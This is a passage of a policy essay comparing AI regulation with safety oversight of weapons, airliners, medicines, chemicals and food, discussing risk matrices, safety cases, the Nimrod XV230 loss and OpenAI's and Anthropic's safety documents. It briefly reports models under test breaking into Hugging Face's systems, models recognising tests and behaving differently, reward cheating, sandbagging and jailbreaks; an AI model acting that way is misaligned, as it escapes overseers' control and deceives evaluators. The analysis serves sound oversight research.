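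The penalty for failing to notify the FDA looks weak. Mondaq reports that a company would not automatically lose the right to sell the ingredient, but the FDA would consider the failure when choosing which products to investigate. Companies may also challenge the FDA's legal authority to require notices. The Marler Blog, whose author represents people who fell ill after eating the Daily Harvest dish, argues that the rule wouldn't have kept the dish off the shelves. That seems right, since the rule would let a company start selling before anyone at the FDA had read its evidence.

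The rule would still give the FDA a list of what is in the food supply and a file to start from when people fall ill. The FDA estimates the cost at about $10.5 million a year over ten years, with a range of $4.1 million to $24.6 million. It couldn't quantify the benefits because it lacked data on the harm that unreported ingredients cause.

New York's legislature passed a bill that would have made companies report their GRAS decisions to the state, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on November 20, 2026. Keller and Heckman's *Governor Hochul Vetoes New York GRAS Disclosure Bill* (2026) reports that she objected to the cost, considered food additives a mainly federal matter and cited the FDA's proposal. She therefore relied partly on a proposed rule that might never become final.

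The next Congress could go further. Nutrition Insight's *US industry and advocates split on GRAS reform as Democrats win Congress* (2026) quotes the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, which wants the FDA to review every new food chemical before sale. The supplement makers' group, the Council for Responsible Nutrition, prefers a public registry that would leave the decision with the company.

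### What the failures have in common

The company often had the missing evidence. Boeing knew how long its test pilot had taken, and TEPCO knew about the 15.7-metre estimate. A regulator can't ask about a result it has never heard of, so a general duty to disclose is hard to enforce. US drug law handles this better. Since 2007, it has required companies to register most drug trials beyond phase 1 in a public database and generally to post the results, even disappointing ones. Outsiders can then see that a trial took place and ask what happened to it. Aircraft makers have no comparable public register of simulator tests.

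Reviewers also depend on the companies they review for data, expertise and sometimes money. More staff would help, but even a large agency will know less about a design than the people who made it. Kelsey succeeded without a better laboratory than Richardson-Merrell's because she could refuse a weak file and make the company wait. A food company that can sell during the review has much less reason to answer a difficult question quickly.

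Companies gain a great deal when a change is treated as minor. Boeing could reuse much of a 1967 approval for the 737 MAX, and the change to MCAS got less scrutiny than a new flight control system would have. The operator of the San Onofre nuclear plant in California replaced its steam generators in 2010 and 2011, after concluding that federal rules let it make the design changes without first getting a licence amendment for them. Thousands of tubes in the new generators wore down unexpectedly fast, one leaked in January 2012, and the plant never ran again.

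The FDA sorts changes in how a medicine is manufactured by their likely effect on the drug. A company needs approval before it sells a drug with a major change. It gives the FDA 30 days' notice of many moderate changes and lists minor ones in an annual report. The company first decides which category applies, but the FDA can tell it that a change needs approval before the altered drug goes on sale.

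## Do the military and industrial comparisons hold for AI models?

An AI developer in California does not need an official's approval to decide that a change to its model is too small to require a new report. On most other points, AI developers also have more freedom than companies that make weapons, aircraft, medicines or chemicals, and about as much as American food companies.

The table covers frontier models in the United States and the European Union, and American rules for everything else. "Food ingredients" means those that companies sell as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS), without FDA approval.

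| | Frontier AI models | Weapons | Airliners | Medicines | New chemicals | Food ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines acceptable risk? | The developer | The Defense Department | The FAA | Congress and the FDA | Congress and the EPA | The law sets the standard, and the company applies it |
| Who tests? | The developer, and outsiders it invites | The maker and the armed services, with independent oversight of major weapons | The manufacturer, under FAA supervision | The company, in trials the FDA can halt | Often nobody, but the EPA can order tests | The company |
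| Who signs? | Company leaders, often unnamed | An official whose rank rises with the risk | The FAA | The FDA | The EPA | The company |
| What is recorded? | A system card, and fuller reports that stay private | Each hazard, its risk level and the signed acceptance | Failure analyses and test results | Trial results and the FDA's reasons | The company's notice and the EPA's finding | The company's reasons, sometimes only in its own files |
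| Who is notified? | The European Commission; the public, under Californian law | The users' representative, for the higher risks | The FAA | The FDA, before human trials | The EPA, at least 90 days ahead | Nobody, unless the company volunteers |
| Who can stop use? | The developer, if it hosts the model; the Commission can seek a withdrawal | Commanders and the department | The FAA | The FDA | The EPA | The FDA, after sale |
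| What happens after a change? | The developer usually decides whether to review the model again | Someone must accept any new or higher risk | The FAA reviews what changed | The FDA must approve major changes first | Some new uses need a new notice | The company decides again |

AI practice most resembles GRAS. In both cases the company tests its own product, judges the results and can start selling without waiting for a regulator to respond. But a food company must meet a legal standard of reasonable certainty of no harm, and no American law sets a comparable standard for frontier models. AI developers face stricter disclosure rules, since the largest must publish a report in California and notify the Commission in Europe. The FDA's proposed food rule is therefore an even closer match, because a company would have to notify the agency but could sell the ingredient during the review.

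Companies in both fields also choose their own outside experts. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), a panel convened by Governor Newsom recommended that California consider having state officials assign the evaluations instead.

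### Khlaaf and West on lowered thresholds

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced established defence risk thresholds with weaker ones of their own. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry.

They start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr separated the engineers' job of estimating how large a risk is from society's job of deciding how much risk to tolerate. He saw experts doing both as a mark of autocracy.

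Starr also distinguished the risk to each person from the risk of one accident that kills many people. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of one death per 10,000 people per year, about the level people accept in everyday life, and a design target far below it. The limit would allow two deaths a year among 20,000 people living near a plant, but 100,000 a year among a billion chatbot users. A product used by that many people therefore also needs a limit on total deaths.

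Khlaaf and Myers West contrast the vague promises in AI safety frameworks with Safety Integrity Levels, which engineers use to grade protective systems such as emergency shutdowns. A system at the lowest level fails 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, while one at the highest level fails less than 0.01% of the time.

GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the forbidden cyber requests in OpenAI's test, which would put its refusals near the bottom of the lowest level. By the rule of three, OpenAI would need about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to support a claim to the highest level. The comparison is a little unfair, because the test used tricks to get round the model's training and OpenAI had classifiers as a second layer. If the classifiers also missed 8.5% of harmful requests, independently of the model, the combined failure rate would be about 0.7%, one level up. But a trick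 that gets past the model may also get past the classifiers. OpenAI published no target for the two layers together, which is what Khlaaf and Myers West object to.

They also think developers test the wrong thing. The FAA certifies a particular aircraft design against rules for that kind of aircraft, not for vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a model that helps to choose military targets has to be tested for that job, because a high score on puzzles or general knowledge is poor evidence that it can do the job safely.

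The argument is strongest for military use, where standards such as MIL-STD-882E already exist and a general benchmark score could take the place of a proper test. The claim that established thresholds have been "replaced" is too strong for civilian chatbots, because none ever applied to them. SaferAI gave companies low scores for risk tolerance, which supports the main complaint that companies are deciding how much risk the public will bear without disclosing the level.

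The history was also less democratic than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. A committee chose the probabilities in the military matrix, and aviation regulators reached their one-in-a-billion standard partly by guesswork. But the people who set these numbers were at least public officials, or worked for them, and they published the numbers, which an AI company could also do now.

In April 2025, the paper dismissed as speculative the fears about what models might do on their own or help criminals do. That judgment now looks wrong, because fifteen months later, models under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems. An assessment limited to a model's intended use would not have covered this behavior.

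### The framework of November 2026

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a short policy document from November 2026, applies the comparison much more literally. It is unsigned, so nobody can check whose "decades of national security expertise" it draws on. It has three proposals:

- Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and attach required safeguards to each level.
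- Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, and review safeguards while the companies build the models.
- AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before use, as weapons do. Contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could be liable for the harm.

It overstates the rules for weapons when it says that every new weapon must pass safety reviews and independent testing before reaching the field. The Pentagon normally requires both but makes exceptions, as it did for the F-35. The statement that AI has no equivalent rules is right about a staff chatbot but wrong about AI built into a weapon, which has to meet the weapon's requirements.

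The document puts Pentagon spending on commercial AI in 2025 at nearly $200 million. The four contracts the department signed that summer could be worth up to $800 million in total, though actual spending may be lower.

The Defense Contract Management Agency has staff in contractors' plants, but they mainly check that the contractor delivers what the contract specifies. If the Pentagon orders a badly designed torpedo, they can confirm that the factory followed the design.

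The point about liability is also roughly right. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1988, a contractor has generally not been liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of the dangers it knew about. The contractor keeps this protection even if it failed to warn of a danger it should have known about but didn't. It is less clear that a company could use this defence for an off-the-shelf model whose specifications the government never approved.

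The hazard levels would be the hardest part to deliver. Officials sort nuclear facilities largely by the measurable quantity of each radioactive material they hold, and no similar measurement exists for AI models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that another proposed federal framework depended on evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and certified assessors that did not yet exist and would take years to create. A government could publish hazard levels in six months, but it would struggle to assign models to them.

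Resident examiners look more practical, since nuclear plants and the largest banks already have them. But they need power as well as access. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but hadn't made the bank fix them in time. The framework gives examiners the job of finding and addressing risks but doesn't specify whether they could hold back a model.

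A broader campaign seeks the same shift of authority without comparing AI models to weapons. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards and to require independent audits.

### One misuse hazard in the military matrix

Suppose a developer tried to use the matrix in MIL-STD-882E for a new public model. The hazard is that someone with basic laboratory training uses the model to make a known biological weapon and kills people.

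The hazard's severity is Catastrophic because someone could die. That column starts at one death, so an attack that killed 10,000 people would get the same rating as a missile accident that killed one. The matrix would need several more columns to tell them apart. AI policy uses much higher thresholds. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would let a court block a model only over a risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties.

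Probability is much harder to estimate. The developer has to estimate how many people will seriously try to use the model for an attack, how often they will get past the safeguards, and how often the model's help will lead to an attack that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The two sets of guesses below are invented, but it would be hard to prove either one wrong.

| Over the model's lifetime | Low guess | High guess |
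|---|---|---|
| People who seriously try | 1 | 100 |
| Chance that each gets past the safeguards | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that the help then leads to a deadly attack | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Expected number of attacks | 1 in 2 million | 2.5 |
| Probability level | Improbable | Frequent |
| Risk level | Medium | High |
| Who could accept it in the military | A programme manager | The service's top acquisition official |

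The two estimates differ by a factor of five million. Better tests could narrow the range on the second line, and laboratory trials could narrow the third a little. But the developer has no good way to count people who are planning an attack and haven't told anyone.

The result also depends on what counts as one item. For missiles, each missile is an item. If a developer counted each conversation as an item, and the model had 100 billion conversations, even the high guess would be one attack per 40 billion conversations. That rate is classed as Improbable, so a programme manager could accept a risk that would probably lead to deaths.

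The standard was not designed for biological attacks, which are intentional. It defines a mishap as an event that causes *unintentional* death, injury or damage.

The standard does better with accidents, because its grades for software don't depend on a probability. If software could cause a death and nobody could step in, engineers have to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth. If they skip any of this work, the standard rates the risk as High. Engineers can inspect every weight in a large model, but they can't yet predict its behaviour from them. An AI agent that can act on dangerous equipment without supervision would therefore be High by default, and a senior official would have to sign for it. This is a sensible way to handle ignorance, and most AI safety frameworks have no equivalent.

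The AI industry has begun to build its own matrix. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a draft framework from the Frontier Model Forum for rating jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards) that help with cyberattacks. Each jailbreak gets four scores from zero to three, for how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to find and how easy it is to use. The scores are combined into a rating from low to critical.

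A tester can observe ease, so the scores avoid invented probabilities. But they rank weaknesses without estimating total harm, so they can help a company decide what to fix first but not whether to release the model. The baseline also changes over time, because a jailbreak scores zero for added ability if attackers can already do as well with other tools. The same jailbreak could therefore score lower in 2028 only because those tools had become more dangerous. The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

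### No fixed use and no theory of failure

Established safety standards begin with a product's intended use and then consider foreseeable misuse. No one could list every use of a general-purpose model the way a drug's label can name a disease and a dose. Ziosi and colleagues also found that methods for anticipating misuse of frontier models are still immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it, which tools they connect and what other companies build on it.

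However, in 2001 about one in five American prescriptions for common drugs was for a use the FDA hadn't approved, and most of those uses had little scientific support. Regulators accept this because a drug must still be approved for at least one use, and it must be prescribed by a doctor who can lose their licence. Most chatbot users have no such intermediary.

The lack of a fixed use is thus a reason for different rules. The developer can test for the few dangers that would be severe whoever uses the model, such as help with weapons. A hospital or an army that uses the model for a particular task can test it for that task, as Khlaaf and Myers West want. Neither can do the other's testing, because the hospital can't search for bioweapons knowledge and the developer isn't familiar with the hospital.

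Engineers also understand aircraft better than anyone understands a large model. They know how metal cracks, so before they build a part they can calculate when it will fail. AI developers train a model and then find out what it can do. Even using simulated conversations, researchers at OpenAI badly underestimated how common one new kind of cheating would be.

A developer that can't predict failures has to look for them, which favours stricter testing. Regulation is still possible, since medicine has the same problem and is regulated. Biologists can rarely predict from theory whether a molecule will help patients, and roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. The FDA therefore has companies enlarge their trials in stages. An AI developer can similarly release a model to small groups before the public, though a few trusted testers are unlikely to include the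 one user in ten million who wants to kill people.

Older methods can still help. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that two hazard analysis techniques from aviation and medical devices revealed dangers in machine learning systems, but the techniques worked only alongside continuous monitoring after release.

### Attackers and products that recognise a test

An average failure rate is weak evidence about a model's safeguards because attackers, unlike ice forming on an aircraft's sensors, study the safeguards and look for weak points.

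Other industries measure how much effort an attack takes. Testing laboratories rate some safes by how many minutes they resist an expert with tools. Evaluators could similarly report how many hours a skilled team needed to defeat a model's safeguards. The result would go out of date as attackers learned, so the developer would have to repeat the test after release and fix any weaknesses found.

The law can also hold a company liable for other people's crimes. Kierans and colleagues point out that a nuclear plant's operator stays liable for harm done by intruders if its security was inadequate, and they want the same principle applied to AI developers. The older industries therefore offer stricter rules for dealing with attackers, as well as different measurements.

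An AI model that detects a test and changes its behaviour has an industrial precedent in Volkswagen's diesel cars. The company sold about 11 million cars with software that detected the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls up. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and the European Union later made road tests part of its approval process.

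Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, whereas a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. This makes the problem harder to investigate, because there may be no engineer responsible and no line of code that proves it. The remedy is much the same and leads to stricter rules. Regulators and developers need evidence from real use, and they should give less weight to a good laboratory result when the product could have detected that it was being tested.

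### Copies, early harm and pace

Nobody can withdraw published model weights from use, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX and the FDA can do with a drug. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), on December 1 Jeff Bezos announced Ergo, an Amazon model with 1.1 trillion parameters that anyone can download, alter and build into products. Few people own the hardware to run a model that size, but others can rent it. If someone finds a serious danger in Ergo next year, Amazon can publish a warning and a safer version, but copies of the original already downloaded will still work.

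Chemicals pose a similar problem. A company can stop making GenX, but it can't collect what is already in a river. The EPA therefore reviews a new chemical before manufacture begins. The comparison supports a similarly strict review before a developer publishes a model's weights.

A model that runs on the developer's own computers can be switched off after release, which supports looser rules than those for drugs or aircraft. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 for every customer in June, but a drug company can't remove pills that are already in people's homes. A regulator can therefore accept more uncertainty when a hosted model is released, provided that someone is monitoring it and will actually switch it off, and that nobody steals the weights.

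*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) made the strongest case for the nuclear comparison, based on how models are produced. A frontier model needs huge data centres and scarce chips. Many steps in the supply chain for those chips have only one to three companies, whereas each of the goods controlled by nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Governments could therefore monitor the training of frontier models at least as easily as they monitor nuclear equipment. Belfield accepted that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the argument. The argument also covers only the making of a model, and a finished model, unlike fissile material, is very easy to copy.

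Belfield's proposals included requiring government approval before some training runs, as governments already do for some risky biology experiments and rocket launches. Such experiments and rocket launches are better comparisons than food or consumer goods for harm that happens before a product is sold. A review when the model was released would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

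Some lawmakers still write bills that focus on the sale of AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that break-in, covers systems offered to others and incidents outside structured testing. But the break-in began inside a test, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains. Harm before a sale is therefore a reason for stricter rules, and older industries already cover this gap with rules that apply before the first live weapons test or the first drug trial on people.

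The pace of AI development is the best argument for looser review requirements. From 2024 to mid-2026, the leading model changed about every seven weeks. If each had needed a 12-month review like a medicine's, about seven new leaders would have appeared before the regulator finished reviewing the first. Even during a 90-day review like the EPA's, the leader would have changed nearly twice. The model on sale would always have been out of date, and people who use AI to find and repair security flaws would have had worse tools than criminals who got newer models elsewhere.

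The pace hasn't slowed much since. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the first days of September. Zvi noted in *AI #195* that by early December Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google had added two models, Hydrogen and Neon.

But a fast-changing product doesn't always need a full new review. Manufacturers change the strains in the flu vaccine almost every year, and the FDA normally approves the new version without another large trial, because the production method is the same and officials know what to check. AI developers could earn similar treatment for an update if they could show that it was small. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that they can't just assume it is.

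The companies also choose their own pace. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30 that the company would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, Phillips reported. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Two weeks is short when outside evaluators say they need weeks for their work, but a company that can wait 14 days for its own reasons can't easily claim that any fixed wait is impossible. Fast development justifies faster reviews with narrower questions, but it is a poor reason to have no reviews.

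### Accepting danger to win a war

Weapons-style rules are less strict than people who want them for AI usually assume. The procedure is strict, but it can allow a very high level of danger. MIL-STD-882E does not forbid a High risk, but only requires a more senior person to sign for it. Aviation rules, by contrast, do not allow any single fault to cause a catastrophe, regardless of who is willing to accept the risk.

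Armed forces have a good reason to use weapons that aren't perfectly safe. An army that waits for a perfectly safe weapon may lose soldiers, or a war, to an enemy that didn't wait. Hegseth's counter-drone memo treats delay as a danger for the same reason. AI companies make a similar argument when they reserve the right to relax their safeguards if a rival goes ahead. But a commander who accepts a risk to win a battle answers to a government and is trying to protect the country. A company that releases a model before its rival also gains customers, and most of the people it endangers never agreed to take part in the race.

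Khlaaf and Myers West fear that military use of AI could weaken civilian safety standards. Civilian standards are often partly based on military ones, and vice versa, so if armed forces accept unreliable models because they think they are in a race with China, weak standards could spread to policing, energy and border control.

Civilian decisions can also take benefits into account. The FDA approves drugs with severe side effects when the disease is worse, and *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft for a federal law from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, ties acceptable protection against catastrophic risk to a frontier model's anticipated benefits. But the patient who risks a cancer drug's side effects is also the one who may recover, while a frontier model may benefit a programmer in Seattle and harm a hospital patient in Manila by helping a criminal lock the patient's records.

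The military partly solves this problem by requiring a representative of a weapon's users to agree to the higher risks, and AI companies could copy this approach. When a company accepts the risk of releasing a model, nobody has to agree on the public's behalf.

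## Can a safety case justify releasing a general-purpose model?

In engineering, a safety case is an explanation, with evidence, of why a developer thinks a disaster is unlikely, detailed enough for other people to find the mistakes. A developer can make one even if it can't calculate the probability of a disaster. A safety case can justify releasing a model, but only in the form and setting the case describes, and it deserves little weight until someone with no stake in the launch has tried to find flaws in it.

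### How a safety case is built

The childminder with the garden pond could write a short safety case. Her top claim is that four toddlers can play in the garden this summer, while she watches, without a serious risk of drowning. Two smaller claims support it. A toddler can't climb the fence, and the gate always closes. For evidence, she measures the fence and opens the gate 50 times to check that it closes. Her argument is that a toddler can reach the water only over the fence or through the gate, so if both smaller claims are true, the pond is out of reach.

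A neighbour might then point out a gap under the fence. All her measurements would still be correct, but the argument would fail. She should also write down any doubts she couldn't settle, such as whether a visitor will prop the gate open. If a six-year-old joins the group, she needs a new case, because the old one covered only toddlers. An AI developer has to be just as specific about the version of the model, its safeguards and tools, who can use it and for how long.

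The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticised a published example of an AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence was sufficient.

A system card can also report evidence, such as how often GPT-6 Astra refused forbidden cyber requests, without drawing a conclusion from it. In a safety case, OpenAI would have to use that refusal rate, and what its classifiers catch, to argue that the remaining risk was acceptable. The Model Report under the EU's Code of Practice is closer to a safety case, because the developer must justify accepting the risk and state what would make that justification fail.

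A safety case still isn't a safety determination. Someone with authority has to read the argument and accept the risk.

### An example: help with a biological weapon

Suppose a company wants to offer a new model to the public. For this one risk, its top claim might be:

> From March 1 to August 31, 2027, offering version 1.0 through our app and API, with the safeguards described here, will add less than 1 in 1,000 to the chance that someone with basic laboratory training carries out a biological attack that kills more than 50 people.

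The limit of 1 in 1,000 is invented, but a real safety case would need to set a limit. The company can support the claim by arguing that the model cannot help attackers, or that its safeguards prevent them from getting dangerous help.

| | The model lacks the ability | The safeguards are sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Even without safeguards, the model gives a novice little more help than older tools do | Very few people who seriously try can get dangerous help |
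| Main evidence | Tests written by experts; trials in which novices do laboratory work with and without the model | Long attempts by skilled teams to defeat the safeguards; records of how quickly staff fix weaknesses |
| Evidence that the tests were good enough | Testers used a version that doesn't refuse, gave it useful tools and checked for sandbagging | The teams had as much time and skill as a real attacker, and attacked the version the public will get |
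| A finding that would defeat the argument | With the model's help, novices complete a step that experts thought was beyond them | Someone finds a method that reliably gets past every layer |

The first argument can hold even if the model is good at biology. If an attack involves five difficult steps and the model can't help with one of them, a novice who relies on it will still fail. But the experts have to be right about which steps are essential, and the novice must be unable to get help with that step elsewhere.

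The second argument needs an estimate of how often the safeguards can fail. Suppose the company expects 20 people to seriously try during the six months. Without safeguards, the model's help would give each of them a 1 in 500 chance of carrying out an attack:

20 × 1/500 = 0.04 expected attacks

This falls below 0.001 only if the safeguards fail for at most 2.5% of these people. By the rule of three, the company would need 120 independent attempts in which the safeguards never failed to support that figure with 95% confidence. Each attempt would have to resemble the whole effort of a determined attacker, which could take weeks, so sending 120 requests would not be enough.

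If 100 people tried instead of 20, the company would need 600 clean attempts. Nobody can count would-be attackers, so the case rests partly on a guess even when the tests are excellent. A good safety case would state that guess and show how much larger the number of attackers could be before the top claim failed.

For open weights, only the first argument is available, and it has to hold even after someone retrains the model.

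### How an argument from inability expires

Suppose experts score 60% on a difficult test of laboratory troubleshooting, and a company treats a score below 50% as evidence that its model can't give a novice dangerous help. Its models score 22% in January, 31% in May and 40% in September. If scores keep rising by nine points every four months, the next model will score about 49%, just under the threshold, and the one after that about 58%, so the company can use this argument for only one more model.

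The argument could also stop holding for a model already on sale. If customers raised the September model's score by 11 points through better prompts or added tools, it would reach 51% without any change to its weights. The top claim therefore needs an end date, and the company needs to repeat the test with the tools people actually use.

Claude Opus 5.5 reached CB-1, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the model is unable to help with known biological weapons. It now relies on safeguards against that danger, and makes the inability argument only for new kinds of weapon.

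The change also gives the company more to do after release. A model that can't help with a weapon needs only occasional retesting, whereas safeguards work only if staff keep monitoring them and fixing the weaknesses that attackers find.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. Safety cases became more widely known after the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that offshore operators write them, and Parliament's new rules barred operators from running a platform until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

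On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, probably because escaped fuel touched a hot pipe. It exploded before the crew could land, killing all 14 people aboard. The year before, its manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod that was supposed to find dangers like this one.

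Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, published the official review in October 2009. He found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. BAE left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and it didn't tell the ministry these figures when it presented the results. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

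He proposed calling the document a "risk case", so that its writers would start by looking for danger. He said it should be short, easy to understand and proportionate to the risk, and that the organisation using the aircraft should write as much of it as possible. He also called for an independent airworthiness regulator, which the ministry set up in 2010. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered risk cases but rejected them.

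An AI company could easily make the same mistake. Hundreds of millions of people have used earlier chatbots without causing a catastrophe, which is real evidence of safety. But the Nimrod's record was better evidence, because it covered three decades of flights by much the same aircraft, while an AI company's record mostly covers models less capable than the one it wants to release.

### Criticism of AI safety cases

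Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI researchers write safety cases too late, since much of the research is about whether tests have found anything wrong with a finished model. They argue that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests without a crash are only part of the evidence. A safety case begun after development can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise to approve a decision people have already made.

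They want developers to start the safety case before training and maintain it until the model is retired. Early decisions might include filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, or rejecting a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. They also object to writing a separate case for each stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another.

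This criticism is strongest against the argument from inability, which at its weakest rests only on testers not having found a danger. Early decisions can give a reason to expect that result. If a company removed the relevant research from the training data and the model then failed the biology tests, the failure is less likely to be due to how the testers asked the questions. But nobody can calculate a model's abilities in advance, so AI safety cases will have to rely heavily on late testing even if developers start early.

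The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a different concern, that safety cases make people reason worse. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That is how the method is supposed to work, but the Nimrod case supports Greenblatt's concern about what people do when their job is to argue for a conclusion.

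One remedy is for someone else to write the opposing argument. An influential 2024 proposal for AI safety cases suggested reviewing a risk case alongside each one. Feakins and colleagues object that the proposal says little about risk cases, and that engineers designed them to replace safety cases. Their point about the history is fair, but it is a weak reason not to have an opposing document. Someone assigned to argue that the Nimrod could catch fire would have had good reason to ask about the open hazards.

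Rapid change also makes safety cases harder to judge, because reviewers need some agreement about what counts as good evidence. In their April 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues found that the pace of AI development has prevented a stable scientific consensus, and that new AI safety practices often fit poorly with established risk management or may even undermine it. An inspector can compare an X-ray of a weld with a published standard, but there is no comparable standard for how much laboratory help from a model is too much.

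A safety case can be easier to adapt than a fixed test. Regulators who use safety cases typically set a goal and let the company show how it meets that goal. If a test no longer suits newer models, the company can replace it without waiting for a new law. However, experts have to judge each case on its merits, and few people outside the developers know enough to do this.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

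On September 28, 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns good scores. OpenAI wants the documents eventually to become full safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star". It conceded that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

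The proposal partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases come too late, since staff would have to make the argument while the model was still changing. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes how the process would work:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave, how it isolates the model and how it monitors it.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
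3. The head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the case. Each of them can veto the run.
4. Internal overseers, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. If staff find a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI follows a prepared plan to pause all the affected runs.

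The dissent is the best part of the proposal, because it makes someone responsible for finding what the authors missed. The vetoes would also make clear who could have stopped a run, which OpenAI didn't say in its posts about releasing GPT-6 Astra. But all three people with a veto are senior managers at a company that is racing its rivals. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi suggested also giving vetoes to the board and technical staff.

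The guidelines also include practical measures to keep the evidence reliable. Staff would store records of what AI agents did in a form that nobody could alter later, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. They would also track how often a model recognises a test, and set levels at which this would block further progress. Without such levels, a team could record that its model recognised half of the tests and still proceed.

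thezvi thought that full adoption would be a great improvement, but that meeting every item still wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He was uneasy about the practice of listing risks one by one. The childminder's neighbour would understand why, since the gap under the fence wasn't on her list.

The Indian Express pointed out that the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not internal use or public release. A model could therefore have a safety case for its training but not for its release. On November 18, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases, but a review in its three-stage process doesn't have to be one.

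### Published cases and their reviewers

No developer seems to have published a complete safety case for releasing a frontier model as of early December 2026. OpenAI has published guidelines but no finished example.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a redacted document from August, comes closest to a safety case for releasing a model. Its chapter on misalignment sets out eight numbered claims, many sub-claims, a list of limitations and an overall assessment of the risk. One of the limitations is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. But the report covers a group of models, so it isn't a case for one particular release.

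Its structure lets readers question the reasoning as well as the results. For example, the third claim is that undetected, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained these models, and its tests of them. Each sub-claim is only that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

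Several weak pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them alone. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a model has a particular problem, and each of four pieces of evidence cuts those odds to a third. If the four pieces are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 81 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), a probability of about 1.2%. But a model that hid its faults well might produce all four reassuring findings. Together they would then be worth little more than one finding, and the odds would be about 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. A reviewer therefore needs to ask how independent the four pieces are.

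METR had reviewed an earlier pilot report, published by Anthropic in October 2025, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, and agreed that the risk was very low. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR more recently questioned the method of a Risk Report but affirmed that the risk is low. This is useful support, but a reader who doubts the method has less reason to trust the conclusion. Anthropic also included a review by Claude, which may well find errors in the reasoning but is hardly an independent judge of whether its developer's models are safe.

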